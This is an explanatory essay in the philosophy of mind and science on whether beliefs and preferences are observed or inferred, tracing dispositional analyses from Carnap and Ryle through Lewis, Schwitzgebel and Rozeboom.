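# Are beliefs and desires observed, or inferred as hidden dispositions?

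## What the question asks

In *Problems with Realism in Economics* (1998), the philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks only a radical sceptic would deny that a parent can know her son prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, or that people can know an aunt believes airplanes fly. How the parent knows is less obvious, since Hausman grants that nobody has ever seen or smelt a preference. She has only observed her son's behaviour. He pointed at the chocolate tub rather than the vanilla, asked for chocolate, and sulked when the shop ran out.

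Perhaps she infers the preference, which is hidden behind what her son does. Or perhaps she knows it in a more ordinary way, much as she knows there is a table in the kitchen. Philosophers of mind, of science and of economics have argued about which it is, and the answer affects how much evidence anyone needs before saying that a person, an animal or a machine believes or wants something.

### Beliefs, desires and dispositions

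Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires and similar states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), philosophers also use the name for a theory of behaviour that our brains supposedly contain, and for the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people would agree to. Nobody doubts that the practice exists, but some apparent cases of it may be something simpler. Suppose John predicts that Betty will stop at a red light. He might reason that she wants to be safe and believes that stopping is safest. He might instead rely on knowing that most drivers stop at red lights, without attributing any beliefs or desires to her. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that people rely on such generalisations more often than his colleagues suppose. The parent, too, could use a rule of thumb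 to predict which tub her son will point at. But she claims to know what he prefers, and that claim is about him even when no ice cream is present.

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines a belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. We can have this attitude without thinking about the matter, so someone who believes that airplanes fly still believes it while asleep. Desire is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from its typical effects. If Nora wants tea, she will usually make herself a cup. If she can't, she will feel the urge to, enjoy the thought of tea and keep thinking about it. Theorists disagree about which of these effects are essential to desire and which merely tend to accompany it. On the most widely held theory, the tendency to act is the essential one. To prefer something, in the everyday sense, is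 to want it more than something else.

A tendency of that kind is a disposition, a property we ascribe to a thing because of how it would behave under certain conditions. Sugar's solubility in water is an example. Contact with water is the stimulus condition, the circumstance in which the disposition would show itself, and dissolving is the manifestation, the behaviour that shows it. A lump of sugar that never touches water is still soluble. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. Many philosophers also posit a base, the property that makes the thing produce the manifestation when the stimulus condition holds. For sugar, this is presumably something about its molecules and how they hold together.

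The child fits the scheme up to a point. When he is offered both flavours, he takes the chocolate; the offer is the stimulus condition and the taking is the manifestation. He still prefers chocolate during a maths lesson, just as a woman who craves a mango still wants one when she has run out and can't face the shop. Unlike sugar, though, the boy can hold back out of consideration for others. He may take vanilla because his sister wants the last of the chocolate, without his preference changing. The parent doesn't know what the base of the preference is, and doesn't need to know in order to be right that he prefers chocolate.

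In the philosophy of science, a theoretical term is a word that nobody can define in the vocabulary of the evidence, so claims that use it can be supported only through that evidence. "Force" is a standard example. *Theoretical Terms in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) explains that every method of determining the force on a particle relies on Newton's second law or some other law of mechanics. By contrast, anyone with a ruler can measure a distance without those laws. If "prefers" is a word like "force", the parent is reasoning somewhat as a physicist does. However, the philosopher David Lewis proposed calling a term theoretical only relative to the theory that introduced it, and counting any word people already understood as part of the evidence vocabulary. By that test, "belief" is not a theoretical term for an economist, though it may have been for the first people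 who used it.

### Four questions in one

"Are beliefs observed or inferred?" sounds like a single question. At least four tend to get mixed up in it:

- Does anyone perceive the state?
- Do people know about it by inference?
- Is it a pattern in behaviour, or a cause of that pattern?
- Does it exist?

Nobody can see an amoeba with the naked eye, but that is no reason to think that there are no amoebae. Philosophers still disagree about whether a biologist using a microscope sees the amoeba or infers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) reports Ian Hacking's view that we see with a microscope and not through it, which makes the instrument more like a tool than a better eye.

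Inference is just as poor a guide to what exists. In *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), Grover Maxwell describes a scientist called Jones who posits "crobes", creatures too small to see, before anyone has thought of a microscope. Jones's critics complain that crobes are unobservable in principle, but crobes are microbes, so they are both inferred and real. Chemists once also inferred phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly give off, and it does not exist. Eliminativists, of whom Paul Churchland is the best known, deny that beliefs exist and expect science to eventually reject them as it rejected phlogiston.

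People can agree on who believes what without settling whether a belief is a pattern or a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) imagines an alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. Nobody knows what goes on inside his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points. His neighbours have presumably gathered this from what he does and says, but that evidence doesn't settle whether the belief is just his pattern of actual and possible behaviour or a stored representation that helps to produce it. Economists have a version of the same dispute. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) define behaviourism as the view that words like "preference" only redescribe people's behavioural dispositions, and mentalism as the view that such words capture phenomena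 as real as electrons.

Saying that beliefs exist also settles little, because things exist in different ways. It is true that the equator crosses the Congo, and this fact gives us information about where the Congo lies and how it moves as the Earth spins. But the equator is not a physical line, and it exerts no force on anything. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, have thought that beliefs are real in roughly this way. Someone who agrees can consistently say that beliefs exist while denying that a belief is an object stored in the head.

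### What "observable" can mean

The word "observable" is also ambiguous. Hausman distinguishes an absolute sense from a naturalistic one, then argues that beliefs and preferences are legitimate in a different way, which he is careful not to call observability.

In the absolute sense, a thing is observable only if experience gives it to us without any inference. Even tables fail this test. If a virtual-reality device gave the parent exactly the sights and sensations of touch that her kitchen table normally gives her, she would have the same experience without the table. So even when the table is there, she must infer it from its sensory effects. She is not aware of inferring anything, and Hausman is willing to call this direct perception as long as one admits that it involves an implicit inference. A philosopher of perception might object that a possible illusion tells us little about what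 happens when a real table is in front of us. But if the argument succeeds, only sense data are observable, meaning the colours and textures as they appear to the parent, and these include nothing that any science describes. Tables and beliefs would then both be unobservable, so this standard does not help us distinguish them.

In the naturalistic sense, which relies on what science has found out about human senses, a thing is observable if one of the five senses can detect it unaided. Minnows are observable, but amoebae would be only if human eyes were sharper. Mass is a harder case, because a balance measures it through its consequences, and it is difficult even to imagine what change in our eyes or ears would let us observe it directly. Beliefs and preferences are not observable either, since no unaided sense detects them. Hausman takes this way of drawing the line from the philosopher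 Bas van Fraassen, who counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because an astronaut could go and look at them, but excludes microbes because no journey would bring one into view. Hausman finds it strange to give this line so much importance, since he sees no reason why whether we can have evidence about minnows or amoebae should depend on the lenses in our eyes.

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, combined something like both tests, holding that direct perception involves neither instruments nor inferences. He also conceded that observation runs on a continuum from plain sensing to very indirect methods, with no sharp line across it, and that physicists were entitled to call temperature observable.

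The boy's preference, then, is not observable in either the absolute or the naturalistic sense. Hausman argues that anyone who doesn't question everyday reality must regard claims about beliefs and preferences as no more problematic than claims about things we can observe. In a footnote, he denies that this makes beliefs and preferences observable. A claim can be as secure as an observation and still rest on inference. A parent who hears the front door slam and a schoolbag hit the floor infers that her son is home, and she knows it about as well as if she had seen him.

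Philosophers of science have lost much of their interest in the boundary between what is observed and what is inferred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them have given up on a foundation of observation free of all theory. Even a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever only if certain theoretical claims about thermometers are true. If that is so, calling a state "inferred" is a much weaker objection than it would have been in the 1930s.

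### Realism and instrumentalism

Realism about beliefs is the view that beliefs exist, and that claims about them are true or false whether or not they help us predict anyone's behavior. Instrumentalism is the view that talk of some entity is a tool for prediction or control and need not be true. Ptolemy's astronomy shows why instrumentalism can be attractive. Ptolemy fitted the motions of the planets using epicycles, small circles that ride on larger ones, which made a much more accurate calendar possible. But epicycles could not fit into a heaven that people believed was full of crystalline spheres. Some people who admired the predictions decided that astronomy was only for prediction. A realist would say that the question about the spheres still needed an answer.

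Hausman breaks scientific realism into four claims: that science aims at truth as well as usefulness; that the claims of theories, including those about unobservables, are true or false; that if a theory is true, the unobservable things it refers to exist; and that we can have good evidence for such theories. People can reject one of these and keep others. Van Fraassen agrees that science seeks truth and explanation, but he thinks we cannot have evidence about unobservable things. The economist Milton Friedman thought the goal of economics was successful prediction and, as Hausman reads him, never asked whether economics dealt with unobservables.

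Instrumentalists differ from behaviourists, although both can sound dismissive about the mind. An instrumentalist will talk about the boy's preference, or about far stranger inner states, as long as doing so helps to predict which tub will empty first. A behaviourist thinks "he prefers chocolate" is just another way of describing the boy's pointing and asking.

The idea of a useful tool is also ambiguous, because a tool can help people predict things, as a barometer does, or change them, as a hammer does. Changing things usually requires knowing more about their causes. Hausman's economic example is the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment that for a while let economists predict one from the other. It broke down when governments tried to use it to control unemployment. Similarly, a parent who only wants to predict her son's order can rely on a pattern in his past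 choices, but to persuade him to order vanilla, she would need to know what makes him choose.

The two main answers to the question are both realist. William Rozeboom (1973), in *Dispositions Revisited*, treats dispositional concepts as theoretical constructs of a primitive science. Applied to the mind, his account makes the boy's preference an unobserved property, which his parent infers from what he does when someone offers him ice cream. Guala (2011), in *Are preferences for real?*, groups Hausman and the philosopher Uskali Mäki together as realists about "commonsensibles". Hausman and Mäki place beliefs and desires in the everyday world that people already know, along with tables and chairs. On their view, an economist who explains a purchase by what the buyer wanted postulates nothing new.

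## Defining a state by what it would make someone do

Rozeboom, Hausman and Mäki all treat the boy's preference as something more than his pointing and asking. A simpler option is to say that "he prefers chocolate" just means that he would take the chocolate if someone offered him both flavours. On that definition, his parent has no hidden property to infer, and she can check the claim by offering him both.

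Logical empiricists wanted definitions like this because they held, as Paterson (2018) recounts in *Doxastic Dispositions*, that a meaningful statement is either true by definition or can be checked by observation. "This glass is fragile" is not true by definition, and if nobody ever drops the glass, it is hard to see which observation would check the statement. They hoped to translate it into a statement about things people can observe, such as knocks and breakages.

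### Why a plain "if" fails

The obvious translation of "this is soluble" is "if this goes into water, it dissolves". The word "if" causes trouble here because the logic that Carnap and his colleagues wanted to use had only the material conditional. In that logic, "if A then B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise, so it means "either not A, or B". On this definition, a thing is soluble if and only if it either never goes into water or dissolves.

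Carnap illustrated the problem with a wooden match that he had burnt up completely the day before. The match never went into water and now never will, so "if it goes into water, it dissolves" is true of it, and it counts as soluble. A copper coin that spends its whole existence in a drawer also counts as soluble for this reason, and it counts as insoluble too, because "if it goes into water, it does not dissolve" is equally true of it. Similarly, a child who has never been offered ice cream would count as preferring chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to chocolate.

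Carnap's remedy was to move the test to the front of the sentence:

> If x goes into water, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves.

This "reduction sentence" has the general form "if x is in stimulus condition S, then x has disposition D if and only if x shows manifestation M." The "if" is still the material one, but it no longer makes the burnt match count as soluble. The sentence is true whether or not the match was soluble, so it doesn't settle which it was. It fixes the meaning of "soluble" only for things that have been in water, and therefore, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we cannot use it to eliminate the word from the language. Carnap accepted this, but many philosophers thought it a serious defect. We most need disposition words for things that haven't been tested. The parent, for example, buys chocolate ice cream because she thinks she knows what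 her son would take, even though nobody has offered him a scoop yet.

Carnap could shrink the gap by adding more tests. Suppose we want to define Joe's belief that there is beer in his fridge, and we write two reduction sentences:

- If someone asks Joe whether there is beer in his fridge, he believes there is if and only if he says yes.
- If Joe wants a beer, he believes there is beer in his fridge if and only if he goes to the fridge.

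Each sentence covers cases that the other leaves open. But together they imply that whenever someone asks Joe the question while he wants a beer, he says yes if and only if he goes to the fridge. This is a claim about how people behave rather than about what "believe" means, and it could be false.

In some people, two tests for the same belief can give conflicting results. *A Defence of Dispositionalism* (Owens 2014) describes patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When experimenters showed such a patient a picture in the left side of his visual field, he could draw the object or pick out a related picture with his left hand, but he could not name it and might deny having seen anything. If we used both drawing and talking as tests of what he believed he had seen, he would pass one and fail the other, and our definitions would contradict each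 other.

### From "does" to "would"

A coin in a drawer would not dissolve if it were put in water, even if it never is. The simple conditional analysis uses this subjunctive "if" to define dispositions. It says that x has disposition D if and only if x would show manifestation M if condition S held. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it. If they were right, we could describe every disposition in terms of possible events, without supposing any further property in the object or person that has it.

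The analysis fails when testing a thing changes it. C. B. Martin published the best-known examples in 1994, and David Lewis supplied a version with a sorcerer, which *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* retells. The sorcerer wants to protect a fragile glass. He does nothing to it for now, but if anyone were about to strike it, he would instantly cast a spell that made it no longer fragile. The glass is fragile, yet the statement that it would break if struck is false, because the spell would change the glass before the blow landed. The sorcerer could also stand ready to make a sturdy glass fragile just before a blow landed, and then the statement would be true of a glass that isn't fragile.

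Lewis tried to save the analysis by requiring the glass to stay the same during the test. Somewhat simplified, his version is that x has the disposition if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if S held and x kept B for long enough, S and B would together cause x to show M. The sorcerer's glass now counts as fragile, since it would break if it kept its present structure. But B is what we have been calling the base. The original analysis mentioned only blows and breakages, and Lewis could repair it only by bringing in a property of the glass that the person calling it fragile may know nothing about. (Whether the fragility simply is B is a separate dispute.)

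Packing material is a problem even for Lewis's analysis. If someone wraps a fragile glass in enough foam, it won't break when struck. The foam interrupts the process that would otherwise lead from the blow to the break, but it leaves the glass's structure unchanged, so it doesn't help to stipulate that the glass keeps B. This example needs no magic, since people commonly pack glasses this way when they move house.

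Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen have defended the simple analysis by denying that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck. On their view, it is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, which it would do. One problem is that unwrapping the glass would then give it a new disposition without changing the glass itself. Another is that a full definition of fragility would have to exclude sorcerers, foam and anything else that might interfere. *On Two Recent Defenses* argues that nobody could complete that list without relying on the concept of fragility. "It would break if struck, unless something stopped it from breaking as fragile things do" is true of fragile glasses, but it would not teach anyone what fragility is.

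### Beer in the fridge

On the simple analysis, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge if and only if he would go to the fridge if he wanted a beer, or perhaps if and only if he would say yes if asked. Both kinds of counterexample have everyday versions. Joe may not have thought about the beer since he bought it. When a friend asks whether there is any, the question reminds him that his brother stayed last night, and he says there probably isn't. He believed there was beer until his friend asked. Or Joe may be stingy and say there isn't any beer when he believes there is. His stinginess hides his belief, just as the boy's consideration for his sister can hide his preference for chocolate.

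In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked what he called the ghost in the machine, the picture of the mind as a private place whose goings-on cause our public behaviour. Someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin, he wrote, will readily say so, object when others deny it and draw conclusions from it. He will also skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters. For Ryle, to call someone a believer is to say that he is prone to all this, so a belief involves more than a single conditional. He compared such statements to season tickets because they entitle us to infer "he will go carefully" from "he is on the ice". They do not report an extra fact hidden behind the carefulness.

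Most philosophers remember Ryle as a behaviourist. Owens thinks this is unfair and contrasts him with Carnap, who held that every sentence of psychology is equivalent to one about the observable behaviour people are disposed to show. Ryle wrote about observable behaviour such as shuddering, but also about things that can't be observed, such as imagining disasters, talking silently to oneself and having a tune running in one's head. Eric Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, cites such passages to claim Ryle as the first, if wavering, advocate of his own view, though he admits this may be a bit optimistic.

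### No behaviour without desire

Suppose the skater is a stuntman whose employer is paying him to fall through the ice. He believes exactly what the cautious skater believes, but he heads for the thinnest part.

Roderick Chisholm made this objection in 1957. In his example, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes. This belief disposes him to go there only if he wants to pick her up and isn't badly confused about how to get there. Peter Geach made the same objection to Ryle that year. His example was Samuel Johnson, who once did penance by standing bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market-place. Geach observed that if Johnson took up his position before the rain started, nobody unaware of his wish to do penance would have recognised this as the behaviour of a man who expected rain.

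Adding the clause that the objection calls for makes the definition circular. Joe's belief that there is beer in the fridge would send him there if he wanted a beer, and his desire for a beer would presumably send him there if he believed there was beer in it. Each definition uses the word that the other was supposed to define, so someone who understood neither word could not learn them from the pair. Joe's behaviour also doesn't settle what he believes separately from what he wants. If he stays on the sofa, he may think the fridge is empty or he may not want a drink, and we can keep either explanation by adjusting what we say about the other state. The parent has the same difficulty, because her son's pointing at the left-hand tub is evidence that he wants chocolate only if he believes that tub is the chocolate one.

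Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, usually avoid the circle by defining belief and desire together. They start with truisms: seeing beer in the fridge usually makes Joe believe it is there, a hot afternoon usually makes him want one, and the belief and desire together send him to the fridge. They then replace the mental words with variables. Joe has some state X and some state Y, such that seeing the beer usually produces X, a hot afternoon usually produces Y, and X and Y together send him to the fridge. This is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A real one would contain many more truisms, so that only a belief could fill the place of X. Schlosser (2020) says in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that behaviourists can use the same method, provided that X and Y can range over the causal bases of behavioural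 dispositions. This removes the circle, but it commits behaviourists to inner states identified only by their causes and effects, and behaviourism was meant to avoid appealing to inner states.

Hilary Putnam attacked the link between mind and behaviour by imagining a society of "super-spartans", who feel pain as badly as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or grit their teeth. He then imagined people who had also stopped mentioning pain. If such people are conceivable, we cannot deduce any outward behaviour from the fact that someone is in pain.

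The super-spartans are a weaker objection than they seem, because they have an overwhelming desire not to show their pain. Pain could still be a disposition to groan even if they always suppress their groans, just as a glass is still fragile when packing keeps it from breaking. Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" are harder to explain away. They have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally incapable of acting on them, and they have no contrary desire whose removal would change that. If we think the weather watchers have beliefs at all, it must be because of what goes on in their minds.

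### Feeling and thinking as well as acting

Schwitzgebel accepts that conclusion. He keeps Ryle's idea that believing is just having certain dispositions, but drops the aim of translating mental language into non-mental language. On his account, to believe something is to match, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects, the "dispositional stereotype" for that belief, which is the cluster of dispositions we are apt to associate with it. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, some of these are dispositions to act, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer or offering a bottle to a thirsty guest. Others are dispositions to have experiences, such as feeling surprise (and not merely looking surprised) on finding the fridge empty. The rest are dispositions to enter other mental states, for example by concluding that there is beer in the house.

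No single item on the list is necessary or sufficient. The account treats belief like a character trait. A hot-tempered man gets angry at small provocations and cools down slowly, and calling him hot-tempered only means that he fits this profile well enough. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), Schwitzgebel extends the account to other attitudes, such as desiring, fearing and loving, so it would also cover the boy's preference.

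The older objections are much weaker against this version. Weather watchers have the right experiences and trains of thought, and their inability to act excuses them from the rest of the profile. The account is still circular, because the stereotype for the belief about the beer includes wanting a beer. That would matter to someone who hoped to eliminate mental words altogether, but Schwitzgebel only wants to know when we can say that a person believes a particular thing, and he sees no harm in mentioning her desires in the answer.

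Schwitzgebel treats interference in the same relaxed way. If Joe won't admit to having beer because speaking would set off a bomb, his silence doesn't count against his believing that he has some. If he denies having any, and he isn't lying and hasn't misunderstood the question, we naturally conclude that he doesn't realise it is there. The cases differ partly in how many of Joe's other reactions would fit the belief. The Joe with the bomb would still be surprised by an empty fridge, and would speak up once the bomb was gone. Schwitzgebel considers turning this into a rule for recognising excuses, but decides the rule would only restate what "other things being equal" already means. He thinks claims about belief are no worse off here than claims in the sciences. For example, rivers erode the outside of their bends unless they are frozen or the bank is made of something that won't wear away,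 and nobody has a complete list of the exceptions.

Schwitzgebel's main argument for the account is that it can describe people who half-believe things. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch she deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs, and she sincerely denies that her own son has any such problem. When he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back. Schwitzgebel says there is no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes it now, while she is working on a client's account and not thinking about her son. She is disposed to feel quite sure that he smokes in some situations and quite sure that he doesn't in others, which is different from being 60 per cent confident, as she might be about an election.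 He thinks that once we have described all those dispositions, there is nothing left to find out about what she "really" believes.

Beliefs still have to be inferred on Schwitzgebel's account. Geraldine's friend cannot feel Geraldine's fear at two in the morning, and most of the profile consists of what Geraldine would do, think or feel in situations that never arise. Anyone who attributes a belief to her has to use a handful of episodes to infer a pattern that covers far more than those episodes. But Schwitzgebel denies that they must also infer a further state behind the pattern that is the belief itself.

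Schwitzgebel's critics doubt that each belief has its own stereotype. Taking an umbrella seems to belong to the stereotype for believing that it will rain, but only for people who would rather stay dry. If the stereotype includes the dispositions of people with every possible desire, Owens argues, almost any behaviour will fit almost any belief. If it includes only what people with typical desires would do, he thinks, it is incompatible with the rest of Schwitzgebel's account. Owens would give up separate stereotypes and fit all of a person's beliefs and desires to her whole set of dispositions at once. He takes this idea partly from Dennett, and in effect it extends Chisholm's and Geach's point to its conclusion.

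### Whether the pattern needs a stored representation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism. On this view, Joe's belief that there is beer in the fridge typically involves a representation in his mind with that content. When he wants a drink, he retrieves the representation, does a little practical reasoning and heads for the kitchen. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, use Schwitzgebel's own terms to contrast his account with representationalism. His account is "superficial" because it identifies belief with a surface pattern, while representationalism is "deep" because it identifies belief with something that causes the pattern.

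Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that the superficial account leaves out the explanation of behavior. Saying that Joe went to the fridge because he was disposed to go there explains little. If he went because he retrieved a stored representation, we have at least the beginning of a causal explanation. Stored representations would also explain why people can generally believe whatever they can say, since speech and belief would draw on the same stock.

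A card-sorting experiment from the 1950s gives the objection some support. People who had to make a pile of the spades and clubs sorted much faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. The natural explanation is that the slower group had represented its task using negations, which take extra work. A dispositionalist can truthfully say that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but that difference is what we wanted to explain. In Geraldine's case, a representationalist can say that she has stored both *he smokes* and *he doesn't*, perhaps in separate parts of her memory, and that different situations call up one or the other.

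Schwitzgebel replies in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that a deeper explanation is better only if there is evidence for the deeper thing it describes. A psychologist might insist that every extravert has an internal switch set to "E", because otherwise nothing would causally explain why extraverts like parties. Something inside extraverts certainly explains their behaviour, but it need not be a single thing, or a switch. Schwitzgebel thinks much the same is true of stored beliefs. He also thinks we gain nothing by saying that Geraldine believes both things. To make sense of that, we would have to say when she acts and feels like a mother who knows and when like one who doesn't, which is just the dispositional description.

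*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) asks how many representations a person would need if each belief were stored separately. Cynthia has four bottles of beer in her fridge. She believes that there are fewer than 100, and presumably also fewer than 101, and so on without end. She can't have stored all of these beliefs separately. The usual answer is that she has stored a few core beliefs and holds the others tacitly, because she could quickly derive them. But this standard counts too many things as beliefs. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but few of us believed that before we did the sum.

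Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could show what is stored. If Cynthia has stored *there are four bottles* and has to infer *there are fewer than 127*, she should take longer to agree to the second. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate such a delay from the time it takes to process a different sentence. He may be too pessimistic about what careful experimenters can do. But they would need to find a sharp division between stored and derived beliefs, and he says that nothing in cognitive science so far supports one. The card experiment doesn't establish that division either. It is good evidence that people represent the task in front of them in a particular form, and that the form affects how well they do it, but much weaker evidence that a separate representation underlies each of the countless things Cynthia believes about her kitchen.

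As a partial compromise, Schwitzgebel allows that a matching representation may turn out to be present whenever someone believes something. A dispositionalist can accept that discovery, just as a personality theorist could accept the discovery of an E switch, without making the representation part of what "believe" means. Owens thinks it matters a great deal that the definition leaves representations out. If beliefs are by definition inner states with a particular causal role, neuroscientists might find that nothing in the brain plays that role, and Churchland would be right that there are no beliefs. If Joe's belief that there is beer in his fridge is only a pattern in what he would do, think and feel, no discovery about how his brain produces that pattern could show that he lacks the belief.

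## Rozeboom's account of dispositions as inferred properties

For Schwitzgebel, people who attribute a belief are describing a pattern and need not suppose that any single thing causes it. Rozeboom thought that disposition words commit us to an underlying cause. On his account, someone who calls sugar soluble is talking about whatever in the sugar makes it dissolve, even if she has never heard of molecules. In the same way, a parent who says her son prefers chocolate is talking about something in him that she couldn't otherwise describe.

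Rozeboom was a psychologist as well as a philosopher of science, and his early research was on animals. According to the University of Alberta, where he taught, he wrote his doctoral thesis on latent learning. In the best-known experiments of this kind, rats explore a maze without food for many days and get only slightly better at reaching the end. Within a day or two of the experimenter putting food there, they make about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there all along. The natural conclusion is that they had been learning the layout for days without showing it. A psychologist who defined "knows the maze" as running through it efficiently would have to say that the rats learnt it in the day or two after the food appeared.

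### From a regularity to a property

Doctors used opium for centuries without knowing how it worked, so it makes a good example for setting out Rozeboom's account in steps:

1. People notice a regularity. Patients who take opium fall asleep, whatever the hour and whoever gives them the dose.
2. They suppose that something about the opium is responsible, and that the opium still has this property while it sits in the jar.
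3. They introduce a word for it. To call opium soporific is to say that it has the property, whatever the property is. At this stage nobody can say which property they mean except by mentioning what it does.
4. Later, somebody may find another way to describe it. In the early nineteenth century the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine from opium.

Ryle and Goodman would have stopped after the first step and added some conditionals. In 1973 Rozeboom accepted that subjunctive conditionals are useful but denied that they give the meaning of disposition words. We expect "If you took this, you would fall asleep" to be true of soporific things, and it suggests a good way to test them. But it can be false of something that has the property, as Lewis's sorcerer showed, and that is no great difficulty if the word refers to the property. When Rozeboom calls disposition concepts constructs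 of a "primitive science", he seems to mean that they are early rather than mistaken. They belong to the stage when people think something is responsible for a regularity but haven't yet found out what.

In 1961 Rozeboom had named the inference in the second step "ontological induction". In ordinary induction we reason from some cases to more of the same kind, as when we conclude that the next patient will sleep because these patients did. Ontological induction starts from a regularity that is awkward to describe and infers a simpler state that would underlie it. Rozeboom considered it a myth that there is no method for arriving at a hypothesis and that one can criticise a hypothesis only by testing it, though most philosophers of science at the time thought so. He argued that as evidence gets more complicated, people infer hidden states from it in a regular way, and that we find the inference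 so compelling that it should count as a basic form of reasoning.

As an example of unwieldy evidence, suppose a café owner offers a regular customer every possible pair from a menu of ten drinks. A full record of her choices has 45 entries, one for each pair. If she always chooses in line with a single ranking, the owner can replace the record with a ranked list of the ten drinks. There are 2<sup>45</sup> possible records, or about 35 trillion, and only about 3.6 million of them fit any ranking. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would produce one of these about once in ten million tries. It is therefore natural to infer that something about the customer keeps her choices consistent. She might have a ranking in her head, or she might just like sweeter drinks more, which would also produce a ranking. Inferences of this kind can be wrong. Chemists who believed in phlogiston also thought they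 had found the simple thing underlying a messy set of facts.

Rozeboom kept up his complaint about method for the rest of his career, objecting decades later that science students learn to begin by choosing a hypothesis to test but get no advice on which hypotheses are worth testing.

### How a word can refer to something nobody has described

The third step raises a worry. If all anyone can say about the property is that it sends patients to sleep, it isn't clear how "soporific" could refer to anything beyond patients falling asleep. In *The Crisis in Philosophical Semantics* (1970), Rozeboom offers an answer for theoretical terms in general. He doesn't discuss disposition words there, but if they are theoretical terms, as he argued three years later, the answer covers them too.

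Rozeboom begins with what he calls datum beliefs, which a scientist acquires without inference and then uses as evidence for other claims. These beliefs need not be certain. He keeps the usual idea that a theoretical term has no definition in the vocabulary of the evidence, but he holds that a term is theoretical only relative to a particular vocabulary, such as the one used to state datum beliefs.

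"Tall" is not theoretical relative to measurements of height. If John's height is 74 inches, we can settle whether he is tall by thinking about what "tall" means, even though the word is vague. "Soporific" is theoretical relative to talk of doses and sleep if the conditional definitions fail.

Rozeboom could think of only three ways for a word to get a meaning. The meaning might be innate. Someone might attach the word to an experience, as a parent does by pointing at a dog and saying "dog". Or the word might get its meaning from how people use it alongside words that already mean something, which is how he thinks theoretical terms get theirs. A synonym doesn't explain this process. If we define "soporific" as "having sleep-inducing power", we still have to explain how that phrase gets its meaning.

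Suppose everyone replaced "soporific" with the nonsense word "blick". Opium is blick, sugar isn't, and people who swallow blick things fall asleep because those things are blick. The sentences lose no meaning. Rozeboom infers that a theoretical term contributes nothing to the sentences that give it meaning, except that it is the same word each time, so we could replace it with a variable. The term then refers to whatever fits the variable, which here is a property that opium has and sugar lacks, and that makes people fall asleep when they swallow things that have it. Everyone understood the words in that description before anyone said "soporific", so we can use an old vocabulary to specify what the new word refers to, even if the old vocabulary has no name for it.

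The same idea tells us when a theoretical sentence is true. Let *t* be the new term, *P* the conditions that its use sets for being its referent, and *Q* something we say about it in the old vocabulary. Then *Q*(*t*) is true if and only if

> ∃*x* [*P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*)]

In words, something meets the conditions, and *Q* is true of it. The formula closely resembles the Ramsey sentence that functionalists use for belief and desire. It may look like a return to positivism because it contains only old words. Rozeboom replies that two sentences can be true in the same circumstances without being about the same thing.

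Suppose the police decide to call whoever broke into a house last night "Jack". The sentence "Jack is left-handed" is true if and only if somebody broke in and is left-handed. Yet the police are talking about a particular burglar, even before they have any idea who it is. If nobody broke in, "Jack" refers to no one, just as "phlogiston" refers to nothing, although both words make sense.

Our conditions for "soporific" include the word "makes", and a strict empiricist may object that nobody observes one thing making another happen. Rozeboom can allow the word, since he requires only that we already understood the old vocabulary. But he does need some causal words in that vocabulary. Opium is also brown and bitter whenever a patient takes it and falls asleep, so without causal words the conditions would not distinguish its soporific property from its color or taste.

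### "Moves his arm", "wants water" and "has a stable preference ordering"

Rozeboom defines "theoretical" relative to a vocabulary, so a word can be theoretical relative to one set of words and observational relative to another. Vocabularies may therefore form layers, with claims in each layer serving as evidence for claims in the layer above.

A man in a café moves his arm towards a jug, and the waiter concludes that he wants water. The waiter infers this from what the man does and says, and from facts such as the heat of the day. No description of arm movements means the same as "wants water", because the man might want water and politely sit still, or reach for the jug to pass it to his wife. So "wants water" is theoretical relative to a vocabulary that includes "moves his arm".

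Chisholm and Geach would point out that the arm movement is evidence of the desire only if the man believes that there is water in the jug. Rozeboom's scheme can allow for this because several theoretical terms can get their meanings together. If we introduce "wants" and "believes" in the same set of sentences, the conditions *P* apply to a pair of states that together make the arm move.

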